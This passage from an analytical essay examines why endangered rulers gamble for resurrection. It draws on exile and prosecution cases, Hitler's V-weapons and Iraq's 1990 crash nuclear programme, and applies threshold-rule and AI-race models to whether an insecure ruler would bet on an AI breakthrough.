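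Kim's explanation is that a ruler worries mainly about prosecution abroad, while a rebel has at least as much to fear from his own government. An amnesty used to offer him safety at home, but international law has made amnesties for serious crimes harder to grant. Most rebel leaders also have little hope of victory because their groups are too weak. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, reportedly asked his lawyers during peace talks whether an amnesty would protect him from the Court, which had issued a warrant for him in 2005. When he learned that it wouldn't, he gave up on the talks and went into hiding across the border.

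A rebel leader's flight may not help to end a war. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, for example, led his Afghan group from exile for 22 years. Kim's study measures who fled and where they went, but not whether the fighting stopped.

She also found that culpable rebel leaders now avoid countries whose laws let their courts try foreigners for war crimes. They seem to avoid ICC members too, but that result is statistically significant only for leaders whose groups had killed more than fifty civilians in a year. The estimate is so extreme that probably no such leader in the data fled to a member country, and with so few exiles, that could be chance.

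### Assad, Duterte and Maduro

Three rulers have fallen into foreign hands, in one way or another, since Krcmaric published his book, and other rulers could draw a different conclusion from each case.

Krcmaric's *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice* (OpenGlobalRights, 2018) named Bashar al-Assad of Syria as a leader who would rather cling to power than go abroad. Assad fought for more than thirteen years, but he fled to Moscow when rebels reached Damascus in December 2024. In August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced him to death in his absence for premeditated murder, torture and crimes against humanity (MercoPress, *Syrian court sentences Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia*, 2026).

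Assad has so far remained safe in Russia. According to Ynetnews, Syria's new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, went to Moscow in 2025 and again in 2026 to demand his extradition, without success. The pressure that worked on Nigeria is unlikely to work on Russia, which doesn't belong to the ICC and whose president has been under an ICC warrant since 2023. Four months before Assad fled, Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh fled to India, which isn't an ICC member either. The United Nations estimates that the crackdown before her fall killed as many as 1,400 people, so she might also count as culpable under Krcmaric's definition. That would make two culpable exiles in 2024, perhaps as many as in the thirteen years from 1998 to 2010.

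Few rulers have a powerful friend to protect them, and that protection can end when the friend's interests change. A ruler who does have one might conclude from Assad's escape that he can fight until his army collapses and still get out alive. Dirsus (2024), in *Bashar al-Assad will find no peace in Moscow*, argues that cornered tyrants usually fight because a good hiding place is almost impossible to find. According to 1News' *Tyrant expert on Assad's future in Moscow* (2025), a Russian official reportedly said that Assad could stay only if he kept out of politics and the media. CVT, an organisation that helps torture survivors, points out that Russia wants to keep its naval base on the Syrian coast, which gives Syria's new government something to trade for Assad.

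Rodrigo Duterte left office without a fight when his term as president of the Philippines ended in June 2022, and he stayed in the country. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., whose father had gone into exile in Hawaii, was at first an ally of the Duterte family, but the alliance broke down. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte on an ICC warrant and put him on a plane to The Hague. His trial over killings in his campaign against drugs opened on 30 November 2026. He is 81 and could receive a life sentence (Corder, 2026, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court over drug crackdown*). A verdict is unlikely before 2028 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte faces ICC murder trial*).

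Duterte's arrest may do more than Assad's flight to discourage culpable rulers from stepping down. Duterte left office as the rules required, and he was safe only while the government found him useful. A ruler who has committed similar crimes might therefore decide never to let anyone else control the police. The arrest might also deter rulers who have not yet committed such crimes. Duterte would count as having retired safely in Archigos, which tracks leaders' fates for only one year after they leave office.

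The capture of Nicolás Maduro weakens an assumption in Krcmaric's 2014 draft. He wrote that even notorious rulers could remain safe at home while in power, because a foreign invasion to enforce an indictment was possible but unlikely. In January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. If office no longer protects a ruler, he has less to gain by staying and should be readier to accept a safe exile. According to press reports, Maduro had offered weeks before his capture to leave Venezuela in return for a full amnesty for himself and his family, and President Trump had refused.

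Very few countries could carry out such a raid, and only against a much weaker country, so most rulers can probably disregard the threat. It is also unlikely to deter atrocities, because Maduro was charged with drug offences, and a better human rights record would not have been a defence.

### Offering leaders a safe way out

An amnesty is the simplest offer, but a leader has to believe it will last. As Kim recounts, Nepal's Supreme Court struck down a proposed amnesty in 2015, and courts in Argentina and Sierra Leone cancelled existing ones. A national amnesty also doesn't bind the ICC. The Court's prosecutor can set a case aside for a time "in the interests of justice", as Dias and Akande explain, and the Security Council can suspend one for a year at a time. Bantekas reports in *Peace, Justice or Both?* that people trying to end long wars in Africa have recently preferred the prosecutor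 to hold back. But the prosecutor can reopen a case and the Council can decline to renew a suspension, so neither measure gives a leader much protection once he has disarmed.

Exile deals have the same weakness, though they can still work when a leader is desperate enough. Taylor left Liberia in August 2003 because rebels were attacking his capital, even though the court for Sierra Leone had already announced charges against him. The Liberian parties signed a peace agreement a week later. The peace held after Nigeria handed him over, and he was eventually tried. But the handover may have made exile deals harder to reach in other countries, since a ruler offered one today knows that Taylor's didn't protect him from trial.

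Keeping the promise would also have done harm, by denying Taylor's victims a trial and giving rulers who were considering atrocities less to fear. A government deciding whether to offer immunity therefore has to weigh ending the current war against preventing future atrocities.

Guarantees are more believable when breaking them would hurt the people who made them. After Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency in 1990, he commanded the army for another eight years, so elected governments had to be careful with him. This kept him safe in Chile but not in London, although Britain sent him home in 2000 on grounds of ill health and he died six years later without a conviction. Boris Yeltsin resigned as president of Russia on the last day of 1999 in favour of Vladimir Putin, who granted him immunity by decree that same day and kept to it. The downside of these arrangements was that the army could intimidate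 Chile's elected government, and that Yeltsin chose his own successor, which gave Putin a great advantage in the election that followed.

The Mo Ibrahim Prize offers leaders money, rather than immunity, for leaving office. Mo Ibrahim, a Sudanese-British telecoms entrepreneur, created it for democratically elected African leaders who govern well and leave when their terms end. Winners originally received $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. Between 2007 and 2020, only six leaders won it, apart from an honorary award to Nelson Mandela. The prize might persuade a decent president who worries about his income not to seek an illegal third term, but six winners are far too few to show whether it has. It can do little about gambling for resurrection, because the leaders with the most reason to gamble usually don't qualify, and money wouldn't keep them out of prison.

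## Have threatened rulers bet on new weapons before?

Rulers in trouble have also bet on weapons that their engineers hadn't finished. From 1943, Adolf Hitler put rockets ahead of all other arms production, and after invading Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein's government tried to build a nuclear bomb in six months. Germany's submarine campaign of 1917, by contrast, used boats that the navy already had.

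A weapons programme counts as gambling for resurrection only if it meets the same criteria as an offensive and the ruler thinks the weapon could be ready in time to save him.

### What Hitler expected from the V-weapons

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft packed with explosives. The V-2 was a 14-metre rocket that carried a one-tonne warhead and fell faster than sound, so nobody could shoot it down. The German army had been working on rockets since the early 1930s, long before Germany was losing the war, but the work became more urgent as Germany's position worsened. Hitler approved mass production of the V-2 in December 1942, when the Soviet army had surrounded a German army at Stalingrad. On 11 June 1943 he ranked the rocket programme "above all other armaments production", according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

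That July the programme's leaders showed Hitler a film of a successful launch. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that Hitler called the V-2 a weapon that could decide the war. General Walter Dornberger, who ran the programme for the army, wrote that Hitler asked for a ten-tonne warhead and 2,000 rockets a month. Dornberger recalled telling him that a bigger rocket would take years to develop and that Germany couldn't make enough alcohol to fuel so many. Both men wrote after the war and had reasons to make themselves look sensible. Dornberger described these technical objections but didn't mention anyone estimating the chance that rockets would drive Britain out of the war.

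Hitler could have worked out that the V-weapons had only a small chance of winning the war. The factory's target was 900 rockets a month, carrying about 900 tonnes of warheads in total. British bombers dropped more than twice that on Hamburg in one night in July 1943, and Germany fought on. The V-weapons could win only if the British public was much easier to frighten than the German public, and Hitler seems to have hoped that it was. In June 1944, days after the first V-1s reached London, his commanders in France asked him to aim them at the Allied invasion force or its ports, although the V-1 was too inaccurate to hit a beach. He insisted on London because he wanted to make the British ask for peace.

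Hitler and his ministers expected to be punished if they lost. The Allies announced in January 1943 that they would accept only unconditional surrender, and later that year they promised to punish the leading Nazis. In March 1943 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that the regime had gone so far, above all in its treatment of the Jews, that it had no way back. He welcomed this because he thought people who had burned their bridges fought harder. His diary entry plainly describes truncated punishment. Under the threshold rule, almost any chance of victory made it worthwhile for these men to keep fighting.

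The safer course for Germany was to stop fighting. Goebbels suggested in September 1943 that Hitler negotiate with Stalin or Churchill, though neither was likely to offer him terms. In June 1944 Field Marshal Erwin Rommel urged Hitler to look for a way to end the war, according to Rommel's chief of staff, and Hitler told him to mind his own front.

### What the V-weapons cost and what they replaced

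British bombers attacked the rocket centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in August 1943. Ten days later, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, the SS trucked 107 prisoners from Buchenwald to a new camp called Dora. The SS made Dora's prisoners turn nearby tunnels into an underground factory and then build rockets there. Peenemünde's chief engineer, Arthur Rudolph, had already recommended using prisoners, partly because this would help keep the work secret, and he asked for 1,400 after Hitler's June order.

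The V-2 probably killed more people during its production than in attacks. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the Dora concentration camp and its subcamps, and about 20,000 of them died. Historians attribute roughly half of those deaths to V-2 production. V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain and V-1s about 6,000, and the two weapons together killed several thousand more in Belgium.

American analysts estimated after the war that making V-weapons in 1944 and 1945 cost Germany as much as 24,000 fighter aircraft, when it was building about 36,000 aircraft of all kinds a year. Weapons and Warfare cites this figure and argues that the missiles shortened the war in the Allies' favour. But Germany couldn't have used 24,000 more fighters well. It built record numbers in 1944 and left many on the ground because it lacked petrol and trained pilots. The V-2 needed neither, since it burned alcohol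 and flew without a pilot. V-weapons also drew Allied bombers away from other targets, as the Allies dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs on V-weapon sites.

Speer later wrote that he should have backed an anti-aircraft missile instead. German engineers worked on four such missiles and never solved their guidance problems, so he would have replaced one doubtful project with another. Ordinary weapons such as guns and tanks would probably have been more useful, although they wouldn't have saved the regime either.

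Rocket production still competed with aircraft production. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) describes how a new programme to build more fighters took over part of the rocket tunnels in 1944, confining missile assembly to the southern half. The SS also made prisoners dig new underground plants nearby. Several thousand prisoners died, and the SS finished none of the plants before the war ended.

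The V-weapons were a long shot by rulers with nothing to lose, but they weren't as high-variance a strategy as the submarine campaign, which brought the United States into the First World War. If they failed, Germany lost money, materials and factory space in a war it was already losing. The larger gamble was to keep fighting, and Hitler would probably have done that without them. He was determined that Germany would never surrender as it had in 1918, and when the V-2 failed to sway the British, he attacked through the Ardennes in December 1944 rather than seek terms.

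The promise of new weapons also helped the regime before any of them worked. Goebbels hinted at them for months to keep people fighting, and many Germans believed him until the first attacks changed nothing. A ruler can therefore gain from announcing a programme even if he privately doubts it will succeed. He gains much less in this way from an offensive, because everyone soon learns how it went.

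### Iraq's six-month plan for a bomb

Iraq had wanted nuclear weapons for many years before it invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. According to *Saddam Hussein's Nuclear Vision* (Cigar, 2011), Saddam saw them as protection against Iran and Israel and as a source of prestige. He promised the head of the programme a solid gold statue of himself if he succeeded. Iraq spent more than $1 billion trying to make its own highly enriched uranium, the material it needed for a bomb. By the summer of 1990 its main plant was at least a year behind schedule.

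Iraq had some highly enriched uranium in fuel that other countries had supplied for its research reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked that none was missing. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), the leadership ordered its scientists in mid-August 1990 to take this fuel and make a bomb from it within six months.

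The order seems to have been a response to the crisis. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) points out that if Iraq had always planned to use the fuel for a bomb by 1991, it should have started work on a suitable missile much earlier. Its main missile project wouldn't have been ready until 1993, and Iraq began a quicker alternative only in August or September 1990.

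It is less certain who gave the order. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, ran the weapons programme until he defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then admitted that the crash programme had existed but blamed Kamil, claiming that he had acted without the government's consent (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2011). This is hard to believe, because Kamil discussed the bomb with Saddam in the autumn of 1990. Saddam also ordered the scientists back to work after the war, according to the memoir of Mahdi Obeidi, a senior scientist in the programme (reviewed in Musings on Iraq, 2026). Saddam must at least have approved of the project, but Kamil may have proposed it.

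The scientists had fallen several months behind by mid-January 1991, when American and allied bombing stopped the work. Albright thinks they were unlikely to finish a device before that summer or the end of the year, and a warhead small enough for one of Iraq's missiles would have taken longer. Albright and Hamza (1998), in *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the remaining time at a few months to a year. Khidhir Hamza had worked on the programme before he defected, and other Iraqi scientists have disputed his account of his role in it.

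A group of American, British, French and Russian weapons designers was much less impressed in April 1992, concluding that bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years. But they met three years before Iraq admitted to the crash programme, so they were probably judging the slower programme that relied on home-made uranium, and the estimates may conflict less than they seem to. Inspectors removed the unused Soviet fuel in November 1991, and Iraq gave up the plan.

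### Was Saddam counting on the bomb?

Saddam's circle was afraid before the invasion of Kuwait. *Iraq versus the United States*, a study that draws on captured records of his meetings, reports that Iraq owed its neighbours at least $80 billion and that its leaders believed Kuwait and the United States were conspiring to ruin it. One of Saddam's deputies, Taha Ramadan, asked his colleagues how the regime could have kept people loyal if it had waited two more years. If death was coming, he said, "let it come while we are standing". Iraqi rulers had reason to fear death, since officers had overthrown and killed King Faisal II in 1958 and Abd al-Karim Qasim in 1963.

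Iraq's safest way to get a bomb was not to invade Kuwait. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it hadn't invaded. But by Ramadan's reasoning, the regime might not have lasted that long. The invasion promised immediate money and oil, but it left Iraq's scientists only months to finish work they had expected to take years.

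Once the crisis began, the safer course was to withdraw from Kuwait before the United Nations deadline of 15 January 1991. But Saddam doubted that withdrawing would make him safe, and the day before the deadline he told Yemeni officials that he had "no guarantees" if he left. This commitment problem would have given him a reason to hold out even if Iraq had not been developing a nuclear bomb.

Saddam doesn't seem to have built his plans around the crash programme to build a bomb. He did try to play for time, for example by stopping some foreigners from leaving the country. A ruler waiting for a bomb would have done the same, but in the captured records his colleagues give other reasons for delay, such as the hope that the coalition against them would fall apart. Saddam also expected Americans to lose heart once they suffered casualties. When he discussed the danger of an American nuclear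 attack with his military advisers, he told them that chemical and biological weapons were "the only things I have".

Saddam also behaved as though he still had something to lose. In late February 1991 he agreed to withdraw from Kuwait because he needed his army to protect the regime. He rejected the American demand to leave within 48 hours, which would have forced him to abandon about half his tanks and artillery there. A larger defeat could still have increased his punishment. The crash programme looks more like a hedge than a bet he relied on to survive.

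Saddam's advisers didn't give him honest odds either. According to *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), leading scientists promised him in 1985 a breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. In the autumn of 1990, Kamil falsely told him that Iraq was on the verge of having nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer argues that dictators like Saddam cause this problem by weakening the institutions that could check what their scientists report.

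If Saddam believed Kamil, he wasn't knowingly making a bad bet. False reports are probably a bigger problem for weapons programmes than for offensives. A ruler can see on a map where his army is, but he has to rely on specialists to tell him how close a new weapon is to completion, and their funding and safety may depend on the answer.

### A ruler who may fall before the weapon is ready

A weapon is no use to a ruler who loses power before his engineers finish it. Suppose a new weapon has a 50% chance of working and would save a ruler if it did. The table gives the chance that the weapon works and is ready while he is still in power.

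| Time until the weapon is ready | Ruler with a 10% risk of falling each month | Ruler with a 2% risk of falling each month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27% | 44% |
| 12 months | 14% | 39% |
| 18 months | 8% | 35% |
| 24 months | 4% | 31% |

Suppose that either ruler could instead launch an attack today with a 10% chance of saving himself. The first ruler should prefer the attack if the weapon would take more than about 15 months, but the second should prefer the weapon even if it would take six years. These figures are invented, and they leave out the value of the ruler's time in office while he waits. But a slow programme, including one in AI, should appeal most to a ruler who sees the danger coming years ahead, because one who expects a coup next month needs something faster.

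The German record fits this. In 1942 physicists told Speer that they couldn't promise an atomic bomb for three or four years, and he let the project shrink. The V-2 was much closer to completion, but the first one didn't land in London until September 1944. German planners had hoped to start firing on the city before the end of 1943. Few threatened rulers have as much time as Hitler, who was still in power when the rocket landed because he controlled Germany tightly and his enemies were still fighting their way towards it.

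A weapons programme can also shorten the time a ruler has left. Enemies who see a dangerous weapon coming have a reason to strike before it is ready, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A large programme takes years and is much harder to hide than an offensive, which an army can sometimes prepare in secret in a few weeks.

### Crash programmes without a desperate ruler

Two cases chosen because they looked like gambles can't show that threatened rulers tend to bet on new weapons. The United States was winning the Second World War when it built the atomic bomb, the most famous crash programme, at a cost of about $2 billion. It began the work because it feared that Germany would build a bomb, and President Franklin Roosevelt had no reason to fear prison or death if the project failed. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, when he had just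 won the war and was as secure as he had ever been. Rivalry between states is enough to explain both programmes.

Some rulers with much to fear have also given up their weapons programmes. Muammar Gaddafi pursued a nuclear weapon for three decades and abandoned the effort in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. He didn't give up much. Braut-Hegghammer found that Libya never came close to a bomb, and that some of its scientists often didn't come to work. But when rebels and NATO aircraft threatened to overthrow him in 2011, he had no time to start again.

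## Would an insecure ruler stake the country on an AI breakthrough?

There is no documented case of a ruler gambling on AI to save himself. The argument that one might do so comes from research on war. Most formal research on AI races doesn't address this possibility because it treats each country or company as a single player, with no ruler whose interests differ from everyone else's.

An AI breakthrough here means an advance that the ruler believes is large enough to reverse his country's decline or secure his rule. It might bring better weapons, faster economic growth or closer control of his opponents. A ruler might hope that AI would solve several of his problems at once, whereas Hitler's rockets could at best have won a war.

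### What the threshold rule implies

For this bet, S is what the ruler can expect if he accepts decline and W is what he gets from a breakthrough. D is what he gets if the project ends in a catastrophe, such as a serious accident, economic ruin or an attack by rivals. The project could also fail harmlessly and leave him where he was. If the chance of a breakthrough is p and the chance of a catastrophe is c, the bet is worthwhile for him when

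c/p < (W − S)/(S − D).

The same rule applies as in war, but only to results that would change the ruler's position. In the invented examples below, a breakthrough is worth 100 to everyone and a catastrophe 0. For the rulers, 100 means secure office and 0 means death.

| Who decides | Value of accepting decline | Largest chance of catastrophe worth accepting for a 10% chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
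| The citizens | 60 | 7% |
| A ruler with a 90% chance of surviving the decline in office | 90 | 1% |
| A ruler who can retire safely | 60 | 7% |
| A ruler with a 10% chance of surviving the decline in office, who will otherwise be killed | 10 | 90% |

The secure ruler is more careful than his citizens would be. The ruler in the last row will accept almost any risk because he has only a one-in-ten chance of survival to lose in a catastrophe. If he counts only his own fate, a catastrophe that kills him and a million other people is no worse than a coup that kills him.

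Few rulers are that selfish. If this ruler thought a national catastrophe was 20 points worse than his own death, he would accept at most a 30% chance of catastrophe. That is still more than four times the chance the citizens would accept.

An elected leader who fears prosecution has the same incentive. Suppose a president has a 15% chance of re-election, and that a breakthrough would guarantee it. If she expects prison, worth 20, after either an ordinary defeat or a catastrophe, she would accept up to a 57% chance of catastrophe for a 10% chance of a breakthrough. If she expects a comfortable retirement, worth 70 after an ordinary defeat and 50 after a catastrophe, she would accept only about a 10% chance of catastrophe. But she would need the breakthrough before the election, and she usually has less control than a dictator over money, the courts and AI companies.

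### What a ruler could bet on

Goemans and Fey list introducing a new weapon as one way a leader can deliberately create risk. With AI, the quickest way would be to skip safety tests, which developers use to check whether a system will help criminals or act against its operators' wishes. Skipping them saves time, has no immediate drawback and is easy to hide, but it could lead to an accident that no government can contain.

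A ruler could instead divert the national budget to computing. This could ruin a poor country, but the results are less extreme than they look, because even without a breakthrough the country would have data centres to use or rent out. It would be gambling for resurrection only if the ruler cut so much other spending that failure would be disastrous.

Deploying military AI early is closer to a gamble in war. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, who study technology races, give the example of an AI adviser that wrongly concludes from intelligence that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. They also describe a system that could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. In a crisis, the rival might launch them while it still could. A ruler who wants quick results might deploy such systems before his officers understand how they fail.

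He could also steal a model from a foreign company. Even a poor and isolated regime can have very good hackers. According to the FBI, North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. But a stolen model at best brings the thief level with the owner, who keeps improving it, and the thief still needs chips to run it. Theft costs little and the usual penalty is modest, so it is often a reasonable bet rather than a desperate one.

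### Does the side that is behind take more risk?

The standard model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

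When there are two teams and each knows only its own capability, x, each chooses a safety level of

x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

The weaker team therefore takes more risk. If e is 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 25%, and one with a capability of 1.5 chooses 75%. If e is 0.5, the same teams choose 33% and 100%.

The gap in capability between the teams matters more when each knows how capable the other is. The leading team then chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by e, so it is more careful when it is far ahead than when it is only just ahead.

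Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model, so that the more capable side might still lose. If states know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones again take more risk. If capabilities are public and luck plays almost no part, the weaker state's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, so it is always less careful. But a state that knows it is hopelessly behind may see little point in racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason most countries have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

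Whether states know the true gap can therefore matter a great deal. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An insecure ruler who exaggerates his progress in AI could likewise provoke the race he is trying to avoid.

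*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over time. In each period, a state can use the best technology it has, use a less powerful version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The state that is behind cuts corners only if losing would be very bad for it and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of winning. A bitter rival in that position is the most dangerous competitor in the model. If the state that is behind catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then achieve the same results more safely.

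Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the idea on 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs as companies racing for a prize. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The more often players chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings.

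Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned to test for it, and the effect was statistically significant in one of their two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The opponent's last move predicted players' choices more reliably. Players' general taste for risk didn't predict their choices, which fits Goemans and Fey's view that people gamble because of the position they are in.

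The experiment's rules also encouraged players who were behind to gamble. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so someone who was going to lose anyway risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. The experiment can't show how people behave without this truncated punishment.

In other recent models, competitors race recklessly even when no one is behind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Once there are enough competitors, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

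Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result for two equally capable countries. A disaster would hurt both countries, whichever one caused it, so the expected harm is the same whether a country goes first or second, and even an enormous potential disaster doesn't deter it from going first. This assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster. Tan describes an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which countries decide before the race starts, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of being first.

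### What changes when a ruler decides

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an enmity of 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Most citizens would much rather live in the world's second most powerful country than suffer a disaster, so their enmity should be well below 1. A ruler who expects to be killed whichever happens has an enmity of 1, even if he has nothing against the rival country.

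This makes both sides less careful. The leader cuts its precautions just far enough that the other side has no reason to undercut it, so its safety level depends on how badly the other side wants to win. Suppose capabilities are public, luck plays no part and the gap is 0.25:

| Who decides for the country that is behind | Enmity | Its safety level | The leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its citizens | 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
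| A ruler who dies if he loses | 1 | 0% | 25% |

The country that is behind still loses. But its ruler's desperation has halved the leader's precautions, and so raised the risk for everyone.

Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph. They described such teams as hating each other, but a ruler could have the same preference without hatred. He would prefer a disaster that crippled both countries if it might leave him in charge of what remained, while a rival's success would certainly remove him from power.

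Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster is always worse than losing. A simplified version of their model, in which the side that is behind has one last chance before it loses for certain, shows how much this matters. If cutting corners brings victory with probability p and disaster with probability d, it is worthwhile when

e > d/(p + d).

With a 10% chance of victory and a 30% chance of disaster, a ruler goes ahead only if his enmity exceeds 0.75. If the chance of victory is 1%, his enmity must exceed 0.97, which is why a weak country gives up. A ruler with an enmity of 1 goes ahead in both cases. In the full model, he might still do better to wait if he had time to catch up, so to go ahead he must also believe that time is running out.

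A similar change affects Tan's result. If two countries differ in how safely they can build AGI and the winner takes everything, the advantage of going first is

(own chance of success × prize) − cost + disaster × (own chance of success − rival's chance of success).

Tan uses this to show that a country that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. For a country that is behind and knows its system is less safe, the last term is negative. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success and its rival has a 70% chance, the prize is 100, the cost is 10 and a disaster would do 200 in damage. Going first is then worth 40 − 10 − 60 = −30, so the country should let its rival win. If a disaster would add nothing to the ruler's own punishment, the last term disappears for him and going first is worth 30 to him. A ruler can therefore gain from going first even when the shared danger gives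 his country good reason to hold back.

Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to including domestic politics. They suggest that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, partly because democracies tend to try harder to limit casualties in war. In their model, an autocracy that cares less about disaster makes the race more dangerous, and a democracy racing against it also cuts corners. But they treat each state as a single player. An autocrat who is secure in office has much to lose from a national catastrophe, so regime type is only a rough guide to how much a ruler would risk.

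### When rivals can sabotage the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) maintain that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance.

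The threat of sabotage can deter a ruler by making failure more painful or by making success less likely. Making failure more painful has little effect on a ruler with little left to lose. The ruler in the last row of the first table would still bet on a 10% chance of a breakthrough if threats of bombing raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 60%. If hackers quietly reduced his chance of a breakthrough to 1%, he would accept at most a 9% chance of catastrophe, so he would give up the project.

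Quiet sabotage may not always be available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that well-protected AI projects could become very hard to hack. Rivals could then threaten only missile attacks, which would make the stand-off dangerously unstable. A desperate ruler would make it even less stable, because he is the leader such a threat is least likely to deter.

Barnett and Scher add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that a stable stand-off requires each side to see what the other is doing and be able to disrupt it. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show that a ruler has told his engineers to skip the safety tests, so the riskiest form of the bet may be the hardest for rivals to notice.

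An insecure ruler might also sabotage the leading country instead of racing it. This could suit a ruler with good hackers or missiles but few AI researchers. But sabotage would only delay his country's decline, and attacking a stronger country's data centres could start a war.

The leading country could try to make decline easier to accept. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one dangerous line of research and the leading country shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact would raise S for the country, but for the ruler only if the shared technology also made him safer. New medicines and better harvests might help him if they made him more popular, but they wouldn't help him much against his generals.

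### Could a late bet succeed?

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether the leading companies are pulling ahead. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that models from the American company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI that helps with the research. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

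If AI speeds up AI research, a country that starts late will fall further behind. This lowers its ruler's chance of success, but it could also make an early gamble more tempting, because he must act soon or not at all. If progress is steady, he has more time and less reason to rush.

Computing power is a further obstacle. The total power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to the research group Epoch AI (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, 2026). If the leading country's computing power grew at that rate, a country starting with a quarter as much would have to multiply its own by 16 to catch up in 18 months.

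Matching last year's technology is much easier than making a breakthrough. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the best models overall. They give an insecure ruler useful AI without a gamble, but his enemies can download them too.

Overtaking the leaders therefore looks like a very poor bet for almost any country except the United States and China. A ruler might still gamble, since gambling for resurrection by definition involves poor odds, but he must believe he has some chance. He may also overestimate that chance, since the managers of a national AI project would have as much reason to overpromise as Saddam's scientists did.

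### Why many rulers would refuse the bet

National decline often poses no immediate danger to the ruler. Venezuela's economy shrank by about three-quarters under Nicolás Maduro, and he stayed in power until American forces seized him. Unlike a lost war, slow decline gives plotters no obvious moment to act together. A ruler in his seventies may also expect to die in office before falling behind in AI harms him. For such rulers S is high, so under the threshold rule they should avoid AI gambles.

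A ruler in more immediate danger may fall before the project can save him, as with earlier weapons programmes. Others may lack the advanced chips or the researchers to attempt it, and money alone won't quickly get them either. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Russia faces even wider sanctions. Good AI researchers can find work abroad, and many would leave a country where they might lose the ruler's favour.

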